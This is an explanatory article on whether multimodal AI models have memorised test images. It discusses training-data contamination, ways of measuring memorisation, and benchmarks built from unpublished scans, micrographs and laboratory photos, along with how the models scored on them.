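# Using unpublished experimental images to test whether multimodal models have memorised their training data

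## What does it mean for a model to have memorised a test image?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It can, for example, describe a photograph of a gel or a brain scan and answer questions about it. Researchers measure this ability with sets of images, questions and known answers. They often take the images from published papers, because these figures are plentiful and come with expert descriptions. Developers use the same papers as training data, so a model that answers correctly about a figure may have interpreted it, or may have recalled the figure or something written about it. One way to tell which is to test the model on images that have never appeared in print, online or in a public dataset.

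Contamination is the presence of test material (the image, question, answer or caption) in a model's training data. A model has memorised a particular training example if it can reproduce or exploit it beyond what it could infer from similar examples. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it.

### How developers build and test these models

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) describes a now-standard design in which an image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a small network, the projector, connects the encoder to a language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model, the encoder produces one list for each patch of the image. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that these lists enter the language model's input just as the words of the question do, and that the model generates its answer from both.

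Each part has its own training history. The language model learns first, from text alone. The encoder usually learns from pairs of images and captions by a method called CLIP. Within each batch of pairs, training moves an image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of all the other captions (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025, *Captured by Captions*). Developers then join the parts and train on images and text together. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) identifies captions, mostly the short descriptions attached to web images, as the primary source of these models' visual ability. The *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence, in which the developers first used image-caption pairs to train only the connecting network, then trained the whole model on roughly 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of captioning, question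 answering, documents, charts and figures. Many developers add further rounds of tuning on instructions, human preferences or problems with checkable answers.

A test figure can enter the training data at any of these stages. Developers often state a training cut-off, the date after which they collected no training data. For a model assembled from parts, the relevant cut-off is the latest one among all the stages.

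A visual question-answering test gives the model an image and a question and compares its reply, which may be multiple-choice or free text, with a reference answer. *SciFIBench* (Roberts, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 multiple-choice questions built from figures in papers on the preprint server arXiv. In half of them the model must pick a figure's true caption out of five, and in the other half it must pick the figure that belongs to a caption. The correct answers are the pairings in the original papers, so a model trained on a paper has also trained on the answers. Roberts and colleagues conceded that there "might be some leakage" but expected no effect on their results, given the scale of the training data. Whether scale gives that much protection depends on what models retain.

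### Four ways a figure can reach a model

For example, a paper might contain a fluorescence micrograph, a microscope picture in which dyes make chosen molecules glow. Cell nuclei appear in blue and a protein in green. According to the caption, the protein has moved into the nucleus after an hour of treatment with a drug. Someone building a test uses the picture with the question "Where is the green protein?" and the reference answer "in the nucleus".

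*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) divides contamination into two types, depending on whether a test item's text appeared in training alone or with its image. For published figures, a finer division into four types is more useful.

The encoder may have trained on **the exact image, without text**. The model may then represent this micrograph better than one it hasn't seen, but the training example doesn't contain the word "nucleus". On its own, this is the least useful of the four to a model that cannot interpret the image.

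If a model was trained on the image with its caption, it needs only to recognise the image, retrieve the caption and answer from the caption's words, which is much easier than working out where green lies relative to blue. Memorisation may also help it answer questions about details the caption leaves out. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes "déjà vu" memorisation, in which CLIP models given a training caption could recover objects from the training image that the caption never mentioned.

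If someone posted the test online, the language model could have memorised **the question with its answer**, "in the nucleus", from text alone, before it was connected to an image encoder. It could then answer without the image. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that this happens with text. It checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models not yet tuned on instructions) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers.

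A model's training data may include a finding in text but not the image that shows it. For example, the paper's abstract or a later review may report that a drug drives a protein into the nucleus. If the question or a label in the image names the drug and the protein, the model can still answer from that text, as a specialist could. If neither is named, the model must first identify what the image shows, and the text helps much less.

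Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, measured how well facts cross between text and images. They invented 100 people, trained a small open model to name them from either written descriptions or portraits, and then tested it on new descriptions and new portraits of the same people. Facts learned in one form carried over to the other, but with a clear loss of accuracy, which was greater from text to images. Larger models scored higher in both forms, but the gap remained. Portraits of invented people differ from images of proteins, so the size of the loss may differ too. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a model could name what an image shows after only reading a description of it.

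What counts as contamination is partly a judgement, and a rule that suits one purpose can miss the micrograph. The DatologyAI Team deleted a training document only when both its image and its text closely matched a test item. By default, the text counted as a match when it contained at least 80% of the test item's four-word sequences. Requiring both matches makes sense because datasets often reuse an image with different questions, and a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts. But the micrograph's caption and the test question would share hardly any four-word sequences, so at the default settings the rule would leave the picture in the training data along with the caption that contains the answer.

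### Memorising an example and learning a kind of image

A model trained on thousands of fluorescence micrographs should do better on new ones. This is learning, which is what the developers wanted. But a correct answer looks the same whether the model learned to interpret such images or memorised the test image.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a neat example from text. Suppose the training data include the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that later produces the digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. Their definition separates the two by asking what the trained model retains about the data over and above the general process that generated them:

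$$\text{unintended memorisation} = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat{\Theta})$$

Here $X$ is the training data, $\Theta$ is the true pattern behind the data, $\hat{\Theta}$ is the trained model, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the data is to someone who knows the general pattern, and the second measures how unpredictable it is once that person also has the trained model. The difference is how much the model has memorised about the specific data. Anything else it holds about the data counts as generalisation. The digits of 2<sup>100</sup> add little to the memorised amount, because anyone who knows arithmetic can already predict them.

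It is general knowledge that a blue nuclear dye marks rounded shapes inside cells, and that green overlapping blue in the micrograph indicates a protein in the nucleus. The micrograph's caption, about an hour of drug treatment, is specific to that image.

Wang and colleagues turned the same idea into a measure of memorisation for image-caption pairs. They compared a CLIP model trained with a pair to one trained on the same data without it, and scored how much more strongly the first model linked the image to its caption. Both models link an easy, typical pair strongly, so its score is low. Pairs with wrong captions scored highest, averaging 0.586 against 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs in the same model, and atypical images also scored high. Striking research figures are often atypical, which might make them easier to memorise, but the study used everyday photographs, so applying its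 result to micrographs is a guess.

A tester uses a model's score on a few hundred images to estimate how well it will do on images outside the test, such as new micrographs. Skill with a kind of image carries over to new examples, so it doesn't distort that estimate. Memorising particular test images makes the estimate too high, because a stored caption raises the test score without helping the model with other images.

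An experiment by Song and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained several versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model, and scored each on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The version trained without any added ScienceQA questions got 61.4% right. Adding 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training portion, which are similar to the test questions but not the same, raised the score to 64.3%. Adding 1,340 of the test questions themselves raised it to between 69.4% and 71.5%, depending on which stage of training included them. The test questions produced roughly three times the gain even though there were fewer of them, and most of the extra gain is hard to explain as better knowledge of science.

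Automated searches for contamination can confuse the two cases. In the audit reported in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), software flagged images that closely resembled test images. Reviewers then looked at every flagged image and found scans of the same type, taken from the same angle, of different patients. A model trained on those has practised on a kind of scan. (Two images of the same patient or specimen would be a harder case.)

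Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model). If that holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes of detail about specific training examples. The training text for one such model was about 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much, so the model could not store most examples in full. This gives some support to Roberts and colleagues' expectation that leakage would not matter.

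A model's limited storage capacity is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation increases with the size of the model and with the number of times an example appears in the training data. A well-known figure may appear many times, in reviews, lecture slides and blog posts. A model can also answer a question about a figure from memory without having stored the whole figure. It only needs an association between the picture's rough appearance and the word "nucleus", which takes very little storage.

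### From the journal page to the training set

Published images can enter training data in a few, largely automatic steps. PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, lets anyone download its open-access articles in bulk. *BIOMEDICA* (Lozano, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extracted more than 24 million image-caption pairs from about 6 million of these articles. Microscopy and clinical images make up 17% of the images, or roughly 4 million. It also collected the paragraphs that refer to each figure, which are typically several times longer than the caption. A model trained on such a record receives both the image and much of what the scientists concluded from it.

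Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, went a step further and turned figures into questions and answers. Their corpus, PMC-MI, draws on compound figures, in which several panels share one caption. They began with 2,177,293 of these, from open-access articles published up to June 2024, and kept figures with mostly medical panels and reasonably full captions. AI models did the rest:

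1. A language model summarised the passages in the article that discuss the figure.
2. The same model added medical background on the terms it found there.
3. A multimodal model described each panel separately.
4. The language model wrote a question and a reference answer from all of this material.
5. A final pass removed anything in the accompanying text that gave the answer away.

The result was 234,956 training instances. About half are questions about individual panels or the relations between them. Others are about the figure as a whole or are multiple-choice, and 38,516 have no image, only a text question and answer.

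If the invented micrograph had been a panel in one of these figures, the PMC-MI training data might have paired it with a question about where the protein goes, or included the finding in a text-only question. A tester who later wrote a question from the same published figure could easily write nearly the same one. Chen and colleagues ran into this overlap in their own project. They had set aside 298 questions as a test, and they deleted 117 training records after a final check showed that the records came from articles also used in the test. PMC-MI is free to download, so other developers can train on it too.

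The June 2024 limit means that PMC-MI cannot contain a figure first published after that date. Other training sets may contain later figures, and the collection from which Chen and colleagues took their figures has since grown.

### What outsiders can see

PMC-MI is unusually easy to check because every record includes the identifier of its source article. The makers of commercial models publish nothing comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, lists training data among the subjects companies are most opaque about, and also notes problems with how they report overlap between training and test data.

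New laws have changed this less than one might expect. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and that the European Union's AI Act asks for a "sufficiently detailed summary". OpenAI's Californian disclosure lists broad categories: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Nobody could tell from that list whether a given micrograph was included. Companies have reasons to be vague. Copyright holders are suing AI developers over training data, and a detailed inventory would help the plaintiffs. The AI company xAI has challenged the Californian law in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets. The company lost a ruling in March 2026 and is appealing.

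Even researchers who control their own training data may be unable to check everything a model was trained on. Chen and colleagues could screen all the data they added themselves, but they could not rule out that the models they tested had already been trained on public test material, because many of those models' training data are not public. The DatologyAI Team searched its whole image-and-text corpus for test items, but it built on a language model that another company had trained, and it acknowledged that its filter could not remove anything that model had already memorised.

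## Why test on images that have never been published?

Outsiders who cannot check whether a model was trained on a published figure can instead test it on an image that is very unlikely to be in its training data, such as a micrograph that has never left a laboratory's computers.

New tests still often use published images. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding* (2026) introduced PlantMicro, a set of 9,718 questions and answers about 5,410 microscope images of plants. Its makers took the images from published papers and institutional repositories, giving priority to datasets that are openly available for research. Even if every question is new, a model may have trained on the images and on the papers' descriptions of them.

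### The argument

The reasoning behind a test on unpublished images has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model cannot recall an image that was not in its training data.
2. This unpublished image was not in the model's training data.
3. So if the model answers a question about this image correctly, it did not do so by recalling the image.

Almost by definition, a model cannot recall an image it never trained on, provided that "training data" covers every stage (the encoder, the language model and all later tuning) and that a near-duplicate, such as a cropped or recompressed copy, counts as the same image. Whether an unpublished image really was absent from the training data is an empirical question. For example, a student may have put a micrograph on a conference poster, and the organisers may have posted a photograph of the poster online.

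It is usually impossible to tell whether a published figure was in a model's training data. *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (2025), which introduces MISS-QA, a test on diagrams from scientific papers, reports this problem after a check of the models' documentation. For an unpublished image, the evidence comes from the owner, who may know where the file has been and who has had a copy.

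*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* tested three models on recordings from two emotion databases available only under certain conditions. The paper argues that this restriction made it "highly unlikely" that the models had already trained on the recordings. The researchers also asked the models to identify the databases and list their contents. No model showed specific knowledge of them, although some recognised a similar dataset. The restricted access is better evidence than the models' answers, because a model could have trained on a recording without being able to name the database it came from.

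Even when both premises hold, they support only a narrow conclusion. Suppose a laboratory repeats the drug experiment from the earlier example and photographs new cells. The model has never trained on the new micrograph, but it may know the finding from a review article. It may have trained on a same-source image, meaning a different picture from the same specimen, patient, experiment, instrument or laboratory. Or it may guess "in the nucleus" because that is a common answer. A correct reply therefore doesn't prove that the model interpreted the picture, and it doesn't show how the model answers questions about published figures.

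A more direct test for memorisation than using unpublished images would be to compare models trained with and without a given image. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* describes "déjà vu" research that did this with CLIP models and image-caption pairs. However, nobody outside the company that owns a commercial model can retrain it without a particular figure. Outsiders can instead test the same model on published and unpublished images, but these images can differ in many ways besides whether the model was trained on them.

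### How the alternatives compare

Testing on figures published after a model's training cut-off is inexpensive and needs no private data. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) automates the whole process, producing a large test on real figures that anyone can inspect. The software downloads papers from arXiv, extracts the figures and tables, and has the multimodal model GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about them. A language model then attempts the questions without the images, and the software deletes the questions it consistently gets right, which removed about 30%. Another multimodal model checks the remaining answers against the images. When people verified a subset by hand, the tested models' overall results on that subset differed by less than 2.5% from their results on the automatic version.

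Other test makers have adopted the idea of continually renewing tests. *MMBench-Live* (2026) justifies this partly by citing the Llama 2 developers' finding that contamination affected over 16% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used text test.

Even a recently published figure may be in a model's training data. It may have appeared in an earlier thesis or talk, and newer models will have later cut-offs. Comparing scores on material published before and after the cut-off can also be uninformative. *Test of Time* (2025) did this with mathematics and physics questions and found no consistent drop in accuracy after the cut-off. In several cases accuracy rose slightly. Memorisation may have made little difference to scores on those questions, or other differences between the older and newer questions may have hidden its effect.

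Researchers can also generate figures with code. In *GRAB*, Roberts, Han and Albanie built a set of 3,284 questions about graphs, most of which they drew with standard plotting software. A typical question asks for the gradient of a line or the correlation in a cloud of points. They argue that most models have "almost certainly" trained on figures in the same style but are unlikely to have trained on these exact figures and questions.

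If a program draws a graph and picks a line's gradient at random, no article or review reports the result, so the model can't answer from text it was trained on, as it might with even an unpublished micrograph. The program also supplies the exact answer and lets the tester adjust the difficulty. In *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026) generated realistic scientific figures with several panels and found that models became less accurate as the numbers of panels and plotted elements rose.

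Low scores on new figures are not in themselves a sign that models had memorised the old ones. When Roberts and colleagues first tested 20 models on GRAB, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash later scored 28.4% on a 500-question version, and both models are now old. GPT-4o scored 14.9% on GRAB and 73.8% when matching figures to captions in SciFIBench, but SciFIBench offers five captions to choose from, while GRAB requires an exact answer and includes questions about the average of ten functions. To isolate memorisation, a tester needs to compare published and unpublished images that are alike in every other respect.

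The main weakness of generated figures is their lack of realism. Roberts and colleagues concede that GRAB may lose some realism, and they added 1,114 questions on graphs they had drawn by hand, placed in screenshots or covered with visual noise. That may be enough for graphs, but a micrograph has uneven staining, debris and out-of-focus cells, and to reproduce these a program would have to simulate both the specimen and the microscope.

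Altering a public image lets researchers compare a model's answers on two versions of the same picture. If someone edits the example micrograph so that the green lies outside the nucleus, a model that relies on the remembered caption will still answer "in the nucleus". Similar changes expose memorisation in text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models' scores fell to those of models that had never trained on the test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) applies the approach to images. However, editing a scientific image can create something no real cell would produce, and a model may then fail because the picture is odd. If the edit leaves the correct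 answer unchanged, the model may still recognise the original and answer from memory.

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for the test image. Finding a copy proves that the image was in the data, without any inference from scores, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it was absent. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu and colleagues compared test images with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central. They flagged 19.8% of the images in a medical test called SLAKE as having an extremely close match using one image encoder, and 4.2% using a stricter one. Open training data often includes the collection they searched, but it is not a full record of what any of the models trained on.

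Searching by file identifier does not require choosing an encoder. However, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), which used this method on scans of tissue slides, notes that it relies on intact labels and cannot check the undisclosed data used to train many image encoders.

For graphs, code is usually the better choice because it can produce new figures with exact answers for very little effort. For micrographs, gels and scans, the realistic options are images from recent publications, which are far more plentiful, and unpublished images. Unpublished images are worth the extra effort when a tester needs to know each image's history, or when too few suitable images have been published.

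### The case for using published figures

Someone might accept the argument above and still think testing on unpublished images is unnecessary. Roberts and colleagues, for instance, expected any leakage in SciFIBench to be harmless because the training data was so large.

Their own results give this view some support. They made the questions hard by choosing wrong captions that closely resembled the right one. On the computer science half of the test, GPT-4o picked the right caption 75.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% when the wrong captions were random. If it had memorised most of the captions word for word, the similar wrong captions should have lowered its score less. However, the researchers had also favoured questions that two earlier models got wrong, which would tend to remove any that those models had memorised.

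They found no clear effect of publication year either. But the figures date from 2010 to 2023, so the newer models may have been able to train on all or nearly all of them.

Controlled experiments with text offer better evidence. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted test questions into the training data of language models. When models of different sizes trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. More training data reduced the effect. A common guideline is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Even 144 copies of a question no longer raised a small model's accuracy once it had trained on a further five times that amount of clean data. Many recent models train on more than ten times that amount in total.

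Bordt and colleagues saw the same forgetting in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Four copies of the test questions, inserted partway through training, raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh data diluted the effect of leaked problems, and that ten or fewer copies hardly improved their models' accuracy. This fits what Morris and colleagues found, that a model memorises less about any single example when the dataset is larger.

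Other experiments suggest the forgetting is incomplete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found the same decline, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant after five multiples of further training. In speech recognition, *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found that adding training data did not dilute contamination, and models remained more likely to generate the leaked sentences.

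A more serious problem for the argument from scale is that a leaked example's effect can return after fading. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*) put five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. The researchers then tuned both groups on similar problems that did not include the test, as developers routinely do. The contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case and by up to 4.

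When the tuning used worked solutions, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests, so it did not reflect greater skill in mathematics or programming. But the result may depend on how the leaked problems entered training. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed them in from the start, and similar tuning made their heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions.

All of these experiments used text, and there is reason to expect less forgetting with figures. Models forget leaked examples as they train on fresh data. Text from early in a language model's training may have trillions of tokens after it. Apart from the encoder's own training, figures usually come in much later, so little training may follow them. Developers introduce them when training the model on images and text together (roughly 30 billion tokens for Zamba2-VL), or in a final round of tuning on questions such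 as those in PMC-MI.

Chen and colleagues, who built PMC-MI, looked for memorisation in two multimodal models. The models reproduced long stretches of the test's questions in about 1% of cases or fewer. But that check covers only the wording of the questions, so it doesn't test whether the models have stored links between figures and their captions. The scale of training probably protects against memorising a figure that appears once or twice early on, but it gives much weaker protection against memorising a famous figure or one that appears in the last stage.

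Another objection is practical, since many people ask models about published figures. A student who uploads a figure from a well-known paper wants the right explanation and may not care whether the model remembered it. In digital libraries, the setting Evans and colleagues have in mind, models would help make published figures searchable. For these uses, a score that includes the benefits of memory is a fair measure, as long as the test figures are about as well known as the ones users ask about.

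Scores on published images are a poor measure of how well a model will handle new ones. A scientist may ask a model about a gel run that morning, and a reader of this month's journals may ask about figures that appeared after the model's training cut-off. Memory can even do harm when a reviewer asks whether a figure supports its caption, because a model that repeats the caption will miss any mistake in it. Roberts and colleagues say that a central aim of SciFIBench is to guide progress towards models that can conduct scientific research. Research produces new images, so a test that serves this aim should include some.

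### What new images cost

In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) recommend creating entirely new stimuli (experimental items) as the best way to avoid outright contamination. For researchers who need existing items, they recommend searching the training data, if it is open, or using methods that try to detect contamination from the model itself. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creativity, recommends items that researchers write after the training cut-off or generate with a program.

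Trott and colleagues, writing about sentences, claim only that new items ensure a model has not trained on the exact same text. They also warn that creating new items is the most time-consuming option and potentially costly, since researchers may need to check them for unintended differences that could affect the results. New micrographs are harder to produce than new sentences because each one needs a specimen, an instrument and someone who can say what the picture shows.

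Testing on unpublished images takes a lot of expert time. Roberts and colleagues used captions as answers because they considered it "unfeasible" to have people write accurate descriptions for enough figures. An unpublished image often has no finished caption, so a specialist has to write both the question and the answer, and ideally a second specialist checks them. This keeps tests small, which makes their results less precise. If a model answers 70% of 100 independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the size of SciFIBench, it is about 2 points.

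Images of people also require consent. A patient who agreed to a research scan may not have agreed to its use in testing a company's AI model. In *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models* (2026), researchers used multimodal models to analyse participants' photographs. They released the models' outputs and anonymised data but withheld the photographs, which might show identifiable people or sensitive surroundings. Other scientists can repeat the statistics but can't compare a model's description with the picture. Tests on private images have the same drawback, since outsiders must trust that the reference answers are right.

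*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* proposes a compromise for tissue slides. Test makers would take slides from hospitals that contributed nothing to the major training sets, which would also exclude many images from the same sources as the training data. They would publish identifiers for the slides but never release part of the test. Eventually, developers would upload their models to an isolated server, so the slides would never leave the server. This protects the images well, but somebody has to pay for the server, and companies would have to hand over models they normally keep secret.

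Ownership can be unclear even when no patient is involved. A university, a funder, an industrial partner and several collaborators may all have a claim on a micrograph, and the person who took it may not be free to share it.

Scientists also risk losing credit for a new finding if an image of it leaks before publication and alerts a competitor. Laboratories therefore have good reason to contribute images they never intend to publish, such as failed stains, blurred fields and repeats of known results. These may be harder to interpret than published figures, or easier to guess, so a difference in scores between the two groups could have causes other than memorisation.

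## Which tests have used unpublished images, and what did they find?

Several research groups have nonetheless built all or part of a test from unpublished images. Five such tests cover medical scans, microscopy, chemistry and other laboratory work, and there are probably others. Even the best models made many mistakes on all five. But the questions were hard as well as new, so difficulty may explain the mistakes, and none of the groups set out to measure how much memorisation raises scores on published images.

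### Where the images came from

RadLE is the smallest test and has the clearest source of new images. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult, anonymised cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists then picked 50: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. A reverse image search found no match in public datasets, and the team has not released the images. All 50 are therefore probably unpublished, although a search can miss a copy and doctors show their most interesting cases at conferences.

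Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, made new images for most tasks in a test called MaCBench. For example, they set up laboratory equipment and photographed it, or plotted experimental data. A model that finished training before a photograph was taken cannot have trained on it. A new plot gives less protection against memorisation, because a model may have trained on the measurements in the text of a paper. Other MaCBench images came from patents, which are public.

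*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEE, a test of 1,116 questions on chemistry, biology and materials science, based on figures from papers and on data from the contributors' own experiments. The images include gels, spectra and micrographs. In the November 2026 version, the team released 1,049 questions and withheld the other 67 (6% of the test) because they contain unpublished data. The share of questions that use unpublished data may be higher than 6%, since the sources recorded for the questions include "personal or experimental" data, but Han and colleagues do not report how many questions came from each kind of source.

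Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 756 questions for *LabOPBench* from what they call "original lab records", including photographs of experiments, instrument screens, spectra and micrographs. Laboratories rarely publish such material, so much of it is probably new to the models. But they do not state that it is unpublished, and they report no check for contamination.

The fifth test is MicroVQA, for which Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,042 questions about 255 sets of microscope images. Their paper, *MicroVQA*, gives two accounts of where the images came from, and they don't quite agree. According to the supplement, every image was either unpublished or from an open-access article that appeared after January 2024. The main text lists the contributors' own experiments, research papers published since 2024, and image databases. An image in a public database has already been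 published, and it may have been online long before 2024. Neither account gives the share from each source, so unpublished images could make up most of MicroVQA or only a small part of it.

MicroVQA and MaCBench are now freely available online. Any private images in them were unpublished only for models trained before the release.

| Test | Made by | Unpublished images | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
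| RadLE | Datta and colleagues | Probably all 50 | 30% |
| MaCBench | Alampara and colleagues | New images for most tasks | Varies widely by task |
| SEE | Han and colleagues | Those in at least 67 of 1,116 questions | 54.9% |
| LabOPBench | Li and colleagues | Probably many, but not stated | 45.8% |
| MicroVQA | Burgess and colleagues | Some, share not stated | 53% |

### What the questions ask

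In RadLE, the model receives one image, with no medical history or answer options, and must give the single most specific diagnosis. A lucky guess is unlikely because the cases include rare conditions such as Joubert syndrome, a brain malformation.

The questions in MaCBench are narrower. A model may have to name a piece of equipment in a photograph, compare the hazards of two laboratory set-ups, or find the highest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern (a graph used to determine how the atoms in a material are arranged). Answers are multiple-choice or numerical, and by default a numerical answer must be within 1% of the correct value.

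LabOPBench tests whether a model can make the kind of judgement a chemist makes during an experiment. Of its 756 questions, 201 concern thin-layer chromatography, so this technique has a large influence on the overall score. It is a quick check in which a chemist puts small spots of a mixture on a coated plate and lets a solvent carry the components up it. In one case, the chemist had applied the spots properly, but the pattern on the finished plate showed that the solvent was unsuitable. A model wrongly concluded that the chemist had applied too much sample.

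MicroVQA covers three tasks: interpreting an image, suggesting an explanation for what it shows, and proposing a further experiment. Twelve biologists wrote about 90 questions each, spending 30 to 40 minutes per question, or more than 500 hours in total. Software then turned their long questions and answers into multiple-choice items. Each set of images has about four questions, so a model that misreads one set may get several wrong. This makes the score less precise than it would be if each of the 1,042 questions had its own images.

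The questions in SEE range from multiple choice to short answers and measurements. Some have several correct options, and a model must select all of them to get credit. The contributors, who hold postgraduate degrees or are studying for a doctorate, adapted the questions from papers or their own laboratory work.

### Who vouches for the answers

Test makers can take the answer to a question about a published figure from the paper. Its authors ran the experiment, reviewers read their interpretation, and later researchers may have corrected it. When the image is unpublished, the test makers have to work out the answer themselves, and if they get it wrong, they will mark correct replies as mistakes.

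The person who made an image is often the best source on what it shows. Someone who photographs a laboratory set-up they built knows what is in the picture, and someone who plots a dataset has the exact numbers. This is an advantage of the new images in MaCBench. Several scientists also reviewed each question before Alampara and colleagues included it.

However, the person who made an image may know things that the image doesn't show. Suppose the scientist who took the example micrograph had also run a chemical test that found the protein in the nucleus. She might give "in the nucleus" as the reference answer, which would be true, even if the image is too blurred for anyone to tell.

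To prevent this, Li and colleagues barred contributors from writing questions that depended on their own memory of an experiment or on conditions they had left out. Contributors also could not normally treat a colour change or a precipitate as sufficient proof that a reaction had finished.

LabOPBench also has the most detailed review procedure of the five tests. Of its 22 contributors, 20 had at least five years of laboratory experience. For each question, the contributors recorded the relevant evidence, acceptable alternative answers, serious errors, and sample answers worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Two other experts then checked that the evidence was sufficient and the answer correct, and a third settled any substantial disagreement. A language model tidied the wording, but people wrote all the scientific content.

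At least two experts in the relevant field cross-checked each SEE question. For RadLE, the two radiologists accepted only cases with a single clear diagnosis that the image alone could support. Datta and colleagues do not report confirming the diagnoses by biopsy or surgery, so some reference answers may only be readings that experts agreed on.

Some of MicroVQA's answers are harder to confirm, because two of its three tasks go beyond what the image shows. When a biologist explains why a cell looks unusual, the explanation is a hypothesis, and if the work is unpublished, it may not have been tested. Burgess and colleagues reviewed samples of each contributor's questions for difficulty, relevance to the three tasks and variety of images. These criteria did not include whether the answers were correct, though each multiple-choice question was also checked for about five minutes.

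Test makers can also check their reference answers by giving the questions to other specialists. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% on RadLE. If these radiologists had no part in choosing the cases, their score is good evidence that most of the reference diagnoses are correct.

The equivalent result for LabOPBench is less reassuring, because five participants with PhD-level training averaged only 45.9% on 100 of its organic chemistry questions, with individual scores from 40.8% to 48.4%. The questions may be very hard. Li and colleagues had asked participants to be concise, so the marking may also penalise good answers that omit a listed detail. Experienced chemists may also disagree with some of the reference answers. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

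Free-text replies must also be marked against a reference answer. Experts marked the RadLE diagnoses blind, but LabOPBench and SEE use AI models as markers. LabOPBench's markers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models it tested. On the 100-question subset, GPT-5.5 gave its own answers 41.7% and Gemini gave the same answers 45.2%, so GPT-5.5 does not seem to have favoured itself.

Li and colleagues also had two experts re-mark about a fifth of the answers from another model, Claude Opus 4.7. The experts' average in each question category was within 1.4 percentage points of the AI markers' average. Han and colleagues had a second AI model re-mark one model's 1,111 answers to SEE, and the two markers disagreed on only one. These checks test how consistently the markers apply the reference answers, not whether those answers are right.

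### How models and people scored

On RadLE, GPT-5 scored highest of the five models, with 30%, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29%. Claude Opus 4.1 came last with 1%. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 50 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 20% to 42%. Longer reasoning hardly helped GPT-5, which in a separate run scored 25% with about 10 seconds per case and 26% with about 66 seconds. Datta and colleagues tested these models in August 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

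Four trainee radiologists averaged 45%, according to the paper's main results. But its breakdown by scan type gives them between 53% and 58% on every type, which cannot average to 45%. Whichever is right, the trainees beat all the models.

GPT-5's mistakes on RadLE suggest that training data can also mislead a model on images it has never seen. When a chest image showed an uncommon condition, such as an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein in the lung, the model tended to diagnose something common, such as pneumonia. Datta and colleagues think this is probably because common conditions dominate the public datasets that models train on.

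LabOPBench tested eight models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%, and the weakest model scored 28.8%. The models scored lowest on the steps after a reaction, such as extracting and purifying the product, with an average of 34.9%.

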